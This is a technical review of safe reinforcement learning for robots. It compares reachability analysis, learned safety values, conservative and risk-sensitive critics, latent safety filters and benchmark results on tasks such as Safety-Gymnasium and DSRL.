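Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the sensor detects every obstacle within its view. This assumption can fail at a descending staircase, where a horizontal laser beam passes over the steps and the map may show the space as free. Depth cameras often miss glass doors. Treating unseen space as an obstacle does not help in either case, because the robot has recorded the space as seen.

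They also assume that the robot knows its exact position. If its estimate drifts by 50 cm, a staircase it mapped correctly earlier may be 50 cm closer than the map indicates. Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025) address this in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* by shrinking the mapped free space at every step by enough to cover the latest position error. The space removed becomes unknown, and the robot can restore it by looking again. Enlarging the obstacles instead would also be cautious, but they would keep growing until they filled the map.

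In their test, a person drove a rover using only its video feed and the map, while a safety filter tried to prevent collisions. With standard maps, the rover hit obstacles it had already mapped, but with the shrinking map it stopped in time.

The guarantee depends on how much the map shrinks. According to a footnote in the 2025 preprint, a scale factor of 2 covers the error in a point's position with 97% probability. But the formula in the same footnote gives only 43% for a factor of 2, and 97% would need a factor of about 9.

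Shrinking the map can also make an old safe set invalid, because a manoeuvre that was safe a minute ago may pass through space that the map no longer counts as free. A robot that combines the two methods would need to correct its safe set whenever the map shrinks, much as it would for a new obstacle.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) includes position error in the reachability calculation. Its state includes the robot's estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate, which changes as the robot moves. The calculation treats unexpected measurements as a bounded disturbance and enlarges the unsafe region according to the current uncertainty, so that each certified state is safe with a chosen probability. The extra variables require a lot of computation on a grid. For a three-state car, fully describing the uncertainty takes six more numbers, which would turn a three-dimensional grid into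 a nine-dimensional one.

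## Learning reachability values with neural networks

A neural network can replace the grid in a reachability calculation. It takes a state as input and estimates the safety value V, so its size does not have to multiply with each added state variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates sums over time, but V is the smallest margin at any time, so the learning method must be modified to train this network.

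### Worst margins and sums on a three-state chain

Suppose a robot always moves from state A to state B to state C, and then stays at C. Its margin l, the distance to the forbidden region, is 2 m at A, −1 m at B and 3 m at C, so it collides at B. Without disturbances, the safety value satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Working backwards, V is 3 at C, −1 at B and −1 at A. State A is unsafe even though the robot is still 2 m clear of the forbidden region.

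Adding the margins would give 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, so the wide margin at C would offset the collision. Adding a cost of 1 for each step in the forbidden region captures the collision but doesn't capture near misses. The total cost from A would be 0 whether the margin at B were 1 cm or 5 m, while V(A) would be 0.01 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Like the undiscounted equation for yes-or-no safety critics, this one has many solutions. C leads only to itself, so V(C) = min{3, V(C)}, which holds for any number up to 3. If a network starts with an estimate of −10, the equation never corrects it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discounted version:

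$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,l(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the estimate of −10 at C becomes 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.7. Its distance from the correct value falls from 13 to 11.7, and each later update removes 10% of what remains. In larger problems, every starting table of estimates also converges to the same solution, because taking a minimum or maximum never increases the largest difference between two tables and multiplying by γ reduces it.

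The discount also distorts the solution. V(A) is now 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7, which still has the right sign, but at γ = 0.5 it would be 0.5, and A would be classified as safe even though the collision is unavoidable. The error always makes states look safer, because mixing in the current margin can only raise V. It also grows with the time left before the collision. If the robot were k steps away, with a margin of 2 m until then, its value would be 2 − 3γ^k. At γ = 0.99 this is positive from 41 steps onwards, or about four seconds at ten actions a second. At γ = 0.9999 the limit is about 4,000 steps, so it helps to raise γ towards 1 during training.

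*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes an earlier formula that multiplies the next state's value by γ instead. This keeps the sign of V correct, but over an unlimited horizon it gives every safe state a value of 0, so V no longer measures how close the danger is. According to the survey, the 2019 formula also converges faster.

The agent trains a critic Q(s,a) to match the right-hand side of the discounted equation, using the observed state that followed each action, so it needs no equations of motion. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues checked the results against exact and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as a grid can handle in practice.

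This version has no opponent choosing the worst disturbance, so the safe set covers only behaviour that occurred during training. For example, it does not protect a robot trained on a dry floor if the floor becomes damp.

### Adding a goal

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) extends the method to tasks in which the robot must reach a target without entering a forbidden region on the way, because a robot that only has to stay safe can do so by never moving. The discounted equation is cautious because discounting acts like a chance that the episode ends at each step, and an episode that ends before the robot reaches the target counts as a failure. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states classified as solvable never includes one from which the task is impossible, and that it approaches the true set as γ approaches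 1.

The proof covers the exact solution of the equation, not a network's approximation of it. In the 2021 tests, the network sometimes predicted success from states where its own policy then failed. The rate of these false successes was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with three state variables, 20% for a lunar lander with six, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tried to reach a target before another caught it.

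Hsu and colleagues handle this by using a simulator to check each action the network proposes before the robot takes it. The simulator follows the learned policy from the state the action would lead to, and the robot goes ahead only if the simulated run succeeds. For the two cars, this reduced false successes to zero, as it must if the simulator is accurate.

The pursuit game shows the limits of such a check when there is an opponent. Hsu and colleagues took starting positions from which the attacking car won against the learned defender, then searched through tens of thousands of alternative action sequences for the defender. For 33% of these positions, they found a sequence that stopped the attacker. A learned policy that simulates gusts of wind may likewise produce gusts far from the worst possible.

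### Reachability as a constraint on the policy

The methods so far use a separate policy to choose reward-earning actions. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), which Yu, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains that policy with the safety value as a constraint. The policy must maximize return while keeping V at or above zero for every starting state from which safety is possible. Because RCRL has a constraint for each state instead of one overall budget, a second network learns a multiplier for each state.

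From states where a violation is unavoidable, RCRL minimizes the worst violation. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this gives the agent no reason to recover. If a robot starts 1 m inside a forbidden zone, its smallest margin is −1 m whether it drives straight out or stays where it is. RCRL also assumes that the environment and policy are deterministic.

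Their method, RESPO, replaces the smallest margin with the probability of ever entering a forbidden state:

$$\phi(s)=\max\Big\{\mathbf 1[s\text{ is forbidden}],\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

This is 1 in a forbidden state, and elsewhere it is the average over possible next states. The agent learns a discounted estimate p(s) of this probability for the safest policy, and uses it to divide its attention between reward and safety:

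$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-p)\,(V_r-\lambda V_c)-p\,V_c\Big].$$

V_r and V_c are the expected return and cost from the starting state, and λ is a multiplier that pushes the cost towards zero. Where p is near 0, the agent seeks reward without violations, but where p is near 1, it ignores reward and minimises the total cost. The robot in the forbidden zone therefore now gains by leaving quickly.

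Which states count as safe depends partly on the discount factor γ, as it does for the critic in CSC. A robot with an unavoidable 0.1% risk of falling at every step will fall eventually, so with no time limit φ is 1 and the agent would ignore reward everywhere. With γ = 0.99, p is about 0.09 and the agent still seeks reward.

Ganai and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems, provided that the critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally the multiplier. In practice, making p learn ten times faster or slower cut the reward by about half, and a hundredfold change in either direction brought it close to zero.

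The 2023 experiments covered six simulated tasks, with five training runs of 9 million steps for each method. In PointButton, a robot must press a series of buttons while avoiding moving objects. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO on this task but had over three times as many violations. In a version of HalfCheetah that penalises running too far backwards, RESPO had no violations after training and the highest reward of the safety methods. It also came close to zero violations in two other tasks, one with a ball that has a speed limit and one with a drone that flies in a circle under random disturbances. A standard multiplier method with a cost budget of zero also had few violations, but it earned almost no reward.

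So RESPO seems better than a fixed budget at finding policies that are both useful and nearly free of violations. It doesn't limit violations during those 9 million steps, a problem Ganai and colleagues leave for future work.

### Solving the equation with a network

When engineers have the equations of motion, a network can learn V from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality, as in the well-known method DeepReach. In the general approach, as Hsu and colleagues explain it, training repeatedly picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the inequality there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Correct values spread backwards in time from the final moment, where V equals l.

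This approach keeps the minimum over disturbances, so it aims at the worst case within the bound, unlike critics trained on experience. It also avoids the discount. But a small error in satisfying the equation can produce a large error in V. The equation describes how fast V changes, so an error of 0.1 m per second everywhere could add up to 1 m over a ten-second calculation. Training reduces only the average error at sampled points, and the error elsewhere may be much larger.

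### Allowing for errors in a learned model

An agent that learns its own model needs a safety value that reflects the model's uncertainty. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, train an ensemble of five networks to predict the next state, and generate short simulated trajectories by picking one of the five at random for each step. The same action can then lead to different trajectories with different smallest margins, so the critic predicts a bell curve for V with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With positive values meaning safe, the certificate accepts an action if

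$$\mu(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a)\ge 0.$$

When k = 2, an action with a mean margin of 50 cm passes if σ is 20 cm but fails if σ is 40 cm. If the margin follows a bell curve, k = 1 corresponds to an 84% chance of staying safe and k = 2 to 97.7%.

The algorithm, DRPO, also trains a shield policy only to maximize μ − kσ. During training, the shield policy acts instead whenever the main policy's action fails the test. During evaluation, the agent tries mixtures of the two policies' actions, varying the mixing weight in steps of 0.1, and uses the passing mixture closest to the main policy's action.

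Yu and colleagues compared DRPO with seven other algorithms, including CSC, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, flying a quadrotor in a circle that partly leaves its permitted height range, and steering two kinds of robot around hazards. Each run lasted only 50 or 100 episodes. DRPO had the fewest violations during training on every task and almost none at the end, though its return was sometimes slightly lower. Removing either the uncertainty term or the shield increased violations during training.

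A separate test varied k from −1 to 3 on one of the steering tasks, with the shield switched off. Higher values reduced violations and hardly changed the return. This is better evidence that caution itself helps than the tests of CSC, where changing the penalty weight made little difference.

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking of methods, because real outcomes may not follow a bell curve. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, a mean two standard deviations above zero guarantees only an 80% chance of safety, and this falls to 50% for a mean one standard deviation above zero, the setting used in the main steering tests. DRPO also uses the discounted equation with γ = 0.99, so it can miss distant dangers.

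### Safety filters inside world models

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets. Its latent safety filter performs the reachability calculation in a world model's latent state, the model's internal representation of an image.

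People first label recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier learns to give safe latent states a positive score and failed ones a negative score, and this score replaces the margin l. A safety value is then trained with the discounted equation on trajectories that the world model simulates. When a policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and a learned safe policy takes over if that state's safety value is too low.

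If the world model's predictions are random, the equation averages over them instead of taking the worst one. Nakamura and colleagues note that designers could replace the average with CVaR or the worst of several samples, which would make the filter more cautious.

The first test of the filter used a simulated car with a known safe set. The filter used camera images and the car's heading, and wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. For a network given the car's true position, these errors were 1.1% and 0.8%. From 250 starting states where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the image-based safe policy succeeded in 240 and the true-position policy in 246. In this small problem, replacing the true state with images reduced performance only slightly.

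In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, the filter predicted at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after they had fallen. The table gives results from 50 runs. SQRL, a filter based on a constrained Markov decision process, blocks any action whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold.

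| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked over a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter was clearly more useful than SQRL with the strict threshold, which rarely let the robot finish. Its effect on accidents is less certain, because the evidence is only 10 failures with the filter against 18 for the unfiltered policy. The filtered robot still knocked something over on one attempt in five, which is far from safe in the sense of classical reachability.

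For the bag of sweets, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories on a real arm, including 1,000 of random actions and 150 deliberate demonstrations of spilling. They then ran a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations 15 times with the filter and 15 times without. The filter reduced runs with a spill by 63.6%, but the robot still spilled in 26.4% of runs, or about 4 of 15. In all but one of those runs, it spilled less than 5% of the bag, whereas without the filter it often spilled about 85%. The filter did not hinder a policy that was already good.

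Later work makes these filters more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) treats many different images as possible forbidden states during training, so a user can specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is in use. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to the humanoid robot Unitree G1, with filters that use a camera, LiDAR or both.

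### How latent filters fail

A filter can account only for what its world model has learned. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the model for the simulated car on recordings without right turns, the filter labelled states unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error makes the car too cautious, but missing data about a hazard can lead to unsafe actions.

Seo and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with an uncertainty-aware filter that also treats latent states as failures if the world model is too uncertain about them. The robot then avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers, provided that the estimated uncertainty is high in the unfamiliar ones.

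Better uncertainty estimates do not help if the latent state leaves out information that matters for safety. A world model learns to predict what comes next, and it can do that well without recording all of this information. If it assigns the same latent state to an image with a block in the robot's path and one with the block beside the path, the filter has to accept both or refuse both.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how cautious this forces a filter to be. They group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. If 30 of 100 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 30%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 30 safe transitions to block every unsafe one in the data.

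One study compared three designs on a visual navigation task. The first added a safety classifier to an already trained world model, the second used the safety labels while training the world model, and the third trained a separate image encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. At the same limit on missed dangers, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. An encoder trained for prediction seems a poor default for safety, though neither kind of encoder can recover what the camera did not capture.

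### What checking after training can restore

An exact reachability solution covers every state and every disturbance within the bound. A learned one can be tested statistically, by drawing random states that the network labels safe and simulating the safe policy from each. If none of 3,000 simulations fails, the true failure rate among such states is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If some fail, the designer can raise the threshold at which the override acts until those states no longer count as safe, then repeat the test with new states. How well the result applies to the real robot depends on how accurate the simulator and its disturbances are. Even a failure rate of 0.1% could include a small region from which the robot always falls.

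Conformal calibration, which Mootz and colleagues apply to latent filters, sets the filter's threshold using n recorded unsafe actions held out from training. The filter gives each of these actions a danger score. To miss at most a share δ of unsafe actions, it refuses any action that scores at least as high as the kth lowest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1), rounded down. With 199 unsafe actions and δ = 5%, k is 10. The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe actions, so a limit of 0.1% requires 999.

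The limit holds even if the network is poor, because a bad score only makes the filter refuse more safe actions. But the limit is an average over possible calibration sets, and it applies to a single decision. If a planner proposed 100 unsafe actions on one trip and the filter's errors were independent, a 1% limit would still allow a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Refusing an action also helps only if the backup policy can keep the robot safe.

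Calibration also assumes that future unsafe situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Unlike an exact safe set, a calibrated filter loses its guarantee when the policy changes enough to propose different kinds of unsafe action. A robot that keeps learning would therefore need new recordings of unsafe situations to recalibrate the filter.

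## The approaches compared on assumptions, guarantees and results

Suppose the delivery robot must choose between two new routes. On the short route, 98% of trips have a return of 10, and the other 2% end in a crash with a return of −100. The long route always has a return of 7. Even if the robot knows these numbers exactly, its choice depends on which approach its designers used.

### One decision under each approach

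The short route has the higher average return, 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. A constrained planner with a failure limit of 3% also chooses it, because a 2% risk is within the limit. An agent that maximises CVaR at 10% takes the long route, because the worst tenth of trips on the short route includes every crash:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{0.02\times(-100)+0.08\times10}{0.1}=-12.$$

An agent that maximises average return prefers the short route as long as fewer than 2.7% of trips end in a crash. For an agent that maximises CVaR at 10%, the threshold is 0.27%, because each crash counts ten times as much. Raising the penalty for a crash has a similar effect. If a crash had a return of −150, the short route's average return would be 6.8, and an agent that maximises average return would also take the long route.

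Reachability analysis does not take the 2% crash rate into account. Suppose the crashes happen when a wheel slips and the robot slides 40 cm towards the stairs. If the disturbance bound covers slides of up to 50 cm, the analysis rules out the short route, even if such slides happen on only one trip in a million. With a bound of 30 cm, it classifies the route as safe, even if half the trips end in a crash. A real safety override could also let the robot take the short route and slow it down near the stairs, an option this example leaves out.

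### The same decision after 50 trials

Suppose the robot doesn't know the crash rate and has made only 50 trips on the short route. The chance that none of them ended in a crash is 0.98^50, or 36%. If none did, every recorded return is 10, so the estimated average and CVaR are both 10 and the estimated crash rate is zero. A naive constrained planner and a CVaR learner will then both take the short route. A critic that predicts a mean and a variance, as in Worst Cases Policy Gradients, would learn a variance of zero.

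The opposite error is also common. There is a 26% chance of two or more crashes in the 50 trips. The estimated crash rate is then at least 4%, so the constrained planner rejects a route that its limit allows.

A more careful agent would use an upper confidence bound. After 50 trips without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. That exceeds the 3% limit, so the agent takes the long route. It then collects no more data about the short route, so the bound stays at 5.8%.

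Getting the bound below 3% would take 49 more trips without a crash, which has only a 37% chance of happening. With a typical record, in which 2% of trips end in a crash, the agent would need roughly 800 trips and 16 crashes to show that the route meets the limit. Few robots would survive that many crashes, so the evidence usually has to come from a source such as a simulator or slower driving.

Among the conservative methods, CAP's penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so it would be ten times smaller after 5,000 trips than after 50. The bias in CSC depends on the ratio between how often the new policy takes a route and how often that route appears in the data. If the data are split equally between the routes and the new policy takes the short route 90% of the time, one update with w = 0.5 raises the estimated crash rate by 0.4, whether the robot has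 made 50 trips or 5,000. If the policy still takes each route half the time, the bias is zero and the critic predicts no danger. CODAC's penalty uses the same ratio, so it has the same weakness.

Fifty uneventful trips don't change the result of reachability analysis unless the designers estimate the disturbance bound from data. If they do, trips without a slide may make the bound too narrow to include a slide.

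### What each approach needs and offers

| | Constrained planning in a learned model | Conservative critics | Risk-sensitive objectives | Reachability on a grid | Learned reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required knowledge** | A cost signal and a budget; for a guarantee, a limit on model error | A failure signal and a failure limit | A reward or cost that covers the accident, and a risk level | Equations of motion, a disturbance bound, the exact state and the forbidden region | A safety margin or safety labels, and a simulator or experience |
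| **Uncertainty addressed** | Randomness, on average; missing data if designers add a penalty | Missing data | Randomness; missing data if the agent uses several models | Any error within the bound | Mostly situations like those in training |
| **Form of guarantee** | Expected cost within the budget | A limited chance of failure, but the bound is uninformative at practical settings | Mostly none for neural networks | No failure from any state in the safe set | A statistical test after training |
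| **Scale** | Camera images | Simulated vehicles and robot arms | Simulated driving and walking | About six state variables | Camera images |
| **Computing cost** | Training a model, and often simulating hundreds of plans per action | An extra network | A larger critic, and more episodes because few are bad | Milliseconds to hours, growing exponentially with the number of variables | Long training, then a quick check per action |
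| **Typical failure** | The planner exploits an error in the model | The critic is too cautious, or misjudges which action is safer | The data lack the accident, or the agent never finishes its task | A real error exceeds the bound, or the safe set is too small to be useful | The network labels an unsafe state safe |

The two reachability columns differ most in their treatment of disturbances. The 2024 survey of reachability in reinforcement learning by Ganai and colleagues lists the largest problem that each major method had handled. All the methods that guarded against a worst-case disturbance needed a model, and none had published results with more than 10 state variables. The methods that handled larger problems, with 112 laser-scanner inputs or camera images, assumed no disturbance or a random one, neither of which protects against the worst case.

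Reachability analysis can use recorded data in place of the equations of motion, but its safety guarantee still depends on other assumptions. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues computed where a robot could end up from noisy recordings of its motion, and corrected any plan that might reach an obstacle (*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, 2022). Their guarantee requires a bound on the noise and a limit on how sharply the next state can change with the current one. Estimating that limit takes many more samples as the number of variables grows. The robot must also be able to brake to a stop and detect every obstacle accurately.

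### What overriding actions does to learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety override need not limit how well a robot can eventually perform. Many researchers have assumed that it does, because the override makes the robot act differently from what the learner proposed. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action is safe here if it is certain to keep the robot in the safe set.

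The filter doesn't change a policy that never fails, so the learner can still find the best such policy. The learner also can't do better than that policy, because the filtered actions never lead to failure, whatever the learner proposes.

The theorem compares the filtered robot with the best policy that never fails. In the route example, that policy takes the long route, so a perfect filter would still lower the robot's average return by 0.8 points. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts in the safe set, and it doesn't cover how fast the robot learns.

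Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, using two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned safe policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop. With this filter, there were no violations during training in any of the five runs per task. The other filter relied on a learned safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) or an ordinary learning algorithm. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as with those two algorithms.

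However, the count covers only the training of the task policy. Both filters rely on a safe policy trained earlier by reinforcement learning in the simulator, where failures do no damage. The filter with no violations also needs an accurate simulator at every step, which a real robot doesn't have.

Overriding can still make learning harder. Suppose the highest safe speed near the stairs is 1 m/s and a filter reduces any faster proposal to 1 m/s. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 m/s then have the same result and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing and compares two ways to build the filter into training.

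If the filter counts as part of the environment, the critic evaluates the proposed speed. It learns that all proposed speeds above 1 m/s are equally good, so the policy gets no signal to slow down. If the filter counts as part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the speed the robot drives, and the learning algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the proposed speed would change the driven speed. Above 1 m/s, that speed would stay the same, so the policy again gets no signal.

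Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, even the individual updates are identical. The two differ when the policy is deterministic. A zero gradient from the filter is exact, but a learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its small errors can leave a slope for the policy to follow.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. When the filter is part of the policy, designers can add a similar term to the policy's training objective or train a second critic to predict future penalties. The table gives average returns for a deterministic algorithm over seven training runs, with values closer to zero being better. The columns with a remedy show the best of the settings tested, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

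| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Heating and battery control | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the environment is better on three of the four tasks when no remedy is used. With a remedy, putting the filter in the policy does as well or better, but training takes 3 to 12 times as long.

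Penalties can also be counterproductive. In the heating task, the agent learned to avoid the filter completely under a moderate penalty, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In the navigation task, the heaviest penalty lowered the return to −48.1 and raised the average number of filter interventions from 84 without the penalty to 97.

These filters choose the safe action closest to the one the learner proposes. Fisac and colleagues' override imposes the same action whatever the learner proposes, so aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same executed action, should be worse. This is consistent with the slow learning in their first quadrotor flight.

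### Average and worst-case costs on the same tasks

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) provides the broadest recent comparison. It uses Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. It runs each trained policy for 100 episodes and measures the average cost over all 100 and over the ten worst.

The first comparison covers five standard methods that limit expected cost. In PointGoal1, a small robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Three methods had returns of about 25, but their average costs were around 50, twice the budget, and the costs in their worst tenth of episodes were 110 to 134. CPO met the budget with an average cost of 19, but its return was only 2.9 and the cost in its worst episodes was still 139.

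Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on the same task:

- a reachability critic that decides when the agent should seek reward and when it should seek safety, much as in RESPO;
- the unspent part of the budget as an extra input to the policy;
- a multiplier that responds to the worst recent episodes;
- a critic that predicts quantiles of the cost.

None of them brought the cost of the worst episodes within the budget. As the penalty on cost increased, the return fell towards zero, but the worst episodes still had costs above about 130.

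Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot needs to go, which could explain the low returns but not the high costs. A robot that starts outside the hazards has zero cost if it stays outside them, and these agents did not learn even this. The test of reachability was also weak. Its critic learned from a yes-or-no violation signal, which doesn't register near misses, instead of a distance, and each setting had only one training run.

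The results for running robots were very different. The next table compares SAC-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost with a multiplier, with Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC, which penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs and explores optimistically. It covers seven of their eight tasks. In the first three, the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return / average cost / worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: return / average cost / worst 10% |
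|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 |

OQ-SAC's success on HalfCheetah may not be due to its risk-sensitive critic, since a version that penalised the average cost instead was just as safe. Standard multiplier methods with a lower internal budget were also just as safe, in single runs. Results depended much more on the task than on the method. A running robot can stay below its speed limit and still earn a lot of reward, whereas the navigation policies rarely produced an episode that was both safe and successful.

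In single runs of OQ-SAC on PointGoal1, reducing the number of hazards from eight to one lowered the cost in the worst tenth of episodes from 177 to 41, which was still above the budget of 25. The return stayed near 27.

Tail limits can also work poorly when every state has a cost, as when a vehicle constantly uses fuel. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on such tasks, methods with CVaR limits, or with the remaining budget as an input, became so cautious that in some cases they rarely reached the goal. Limits on the average cost worked much better.

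### Expected cost against reachability

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly. CAL and ALGD use a multiplier to limit expected cost to 25. RAC, RESPO and the paper's own method, SSM, use learned reachability values. The table gives final results from five training runs on two speed-limited robots.

| Method | Approach | Swimmer: reward / cost | HalfCheetah: reward / cost |
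|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Expected cost | 31 / 27.9 | 2,631 / 28.3 |
| ALGD | Expected cost | 49 / 6.5 | 2,695 / 42.0 |
| RAC | Reachability | 75 / 14.5 | 5,014 / 391.7 |
| RESPO | Reachability | 37 / 8.4 | 2,323 / 8.4 |
| SSM | Reachability | 45 / 0.5 | 2,754 / 0.0 |

SSM and RESPO kept cost within 25 on both tasks, while neither expected-cost method did. But RAC had by far the highest cost in the table. Two of its five HalfCheetah runs broke the speed limit at almost every step and account for nearly all of its average cost. A reachability objective therefore doesn't guarantee safe behavior when training fails.

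RESPO also trained for 10 million steps and the others for 1 million, so its lower cost may partly reflect longer training. SSM has a different advantage because its policy is a diffusion model, a kind of network that can represent several separate good actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a policy that chooses from a single bell curve may choose an action between the two and hit the obstacle. In a separate test without reachability, a diffusion policy earned more reward at a lower cost than a bell-curve policy, so some of SSM's success is probably due to its type of policy.

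The comparison also covered two quadrotor tasks and a simulated F-16. Each method predicted which starting states were safe, and a test flight then checked the prediction. On every task, CAL wrongly accepted more unsafe states than any other method. This is unsurprising because its critic learns to predict an expected cost and was not designed to classify states.

Li and colleagues show that a safety margin as large as the critic's error would keep unsafe states from being classified as safe. However, they have no bound on that error, and they used a margin of zero in their experiments.

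### Average and tail limits on one robot

A comparison is also fairer when every method uses the same underlying algorithm. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their method, VIA, with others in this way on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Each step within 50 cm of an obstacle had a cost of 1.

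| Method | Limit applies to | Success | Collisions | Average cost | States that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR, bell curve | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR, quantiles | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
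| VIA | CVaR, quantiles | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA did best, but the other two CVaR methods did worse than RCPO, which limits only the average. So the table doesn't show that tail limits are better in general. The tests were also small, with ten routes and five training runs per method. VIA's collision rate corresponds to about one collision and RCPO's to two.

The last column comes from a check run after training. For each state, the check computes every action the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then simulates nine of those actions for one control step. VIA passed more often than RCPO despite a higher cost, so He et al. conclude that the check reveals risks hidden by the average cost.

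The rest of the column gives reason for doubt. TD3, which has no safety constraint, passed the check more often than RCPO despite colliding almost four times as often. When the team moved VIA to a real robot for 500 trials, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, but the share of states that passed hardly changed (99.2%). A one-step-ahead check can easily miss a robot that is approaching danger more slowly.

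### Methods that learn from recordings

The main shared test for offline methods is a benchmark called DSRL. It reports each policy's average cost as a multiple of the limit, so a score of up to 1 counts as safe. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives results for several approaches. On PointCircle1, where a robot earns reward by circling, they include:

| Method | Approach | Reward | Cost (limit 1) |
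|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | Multiplier on expected cost | 0.54 | 2.38 |
| CPQ | Conservative cost critic | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| FISOR | Reachability | 0.43 | 14.93 |
| CDT | Imitates recordings with the desired reward and cost | 0.57 | 0.67 |

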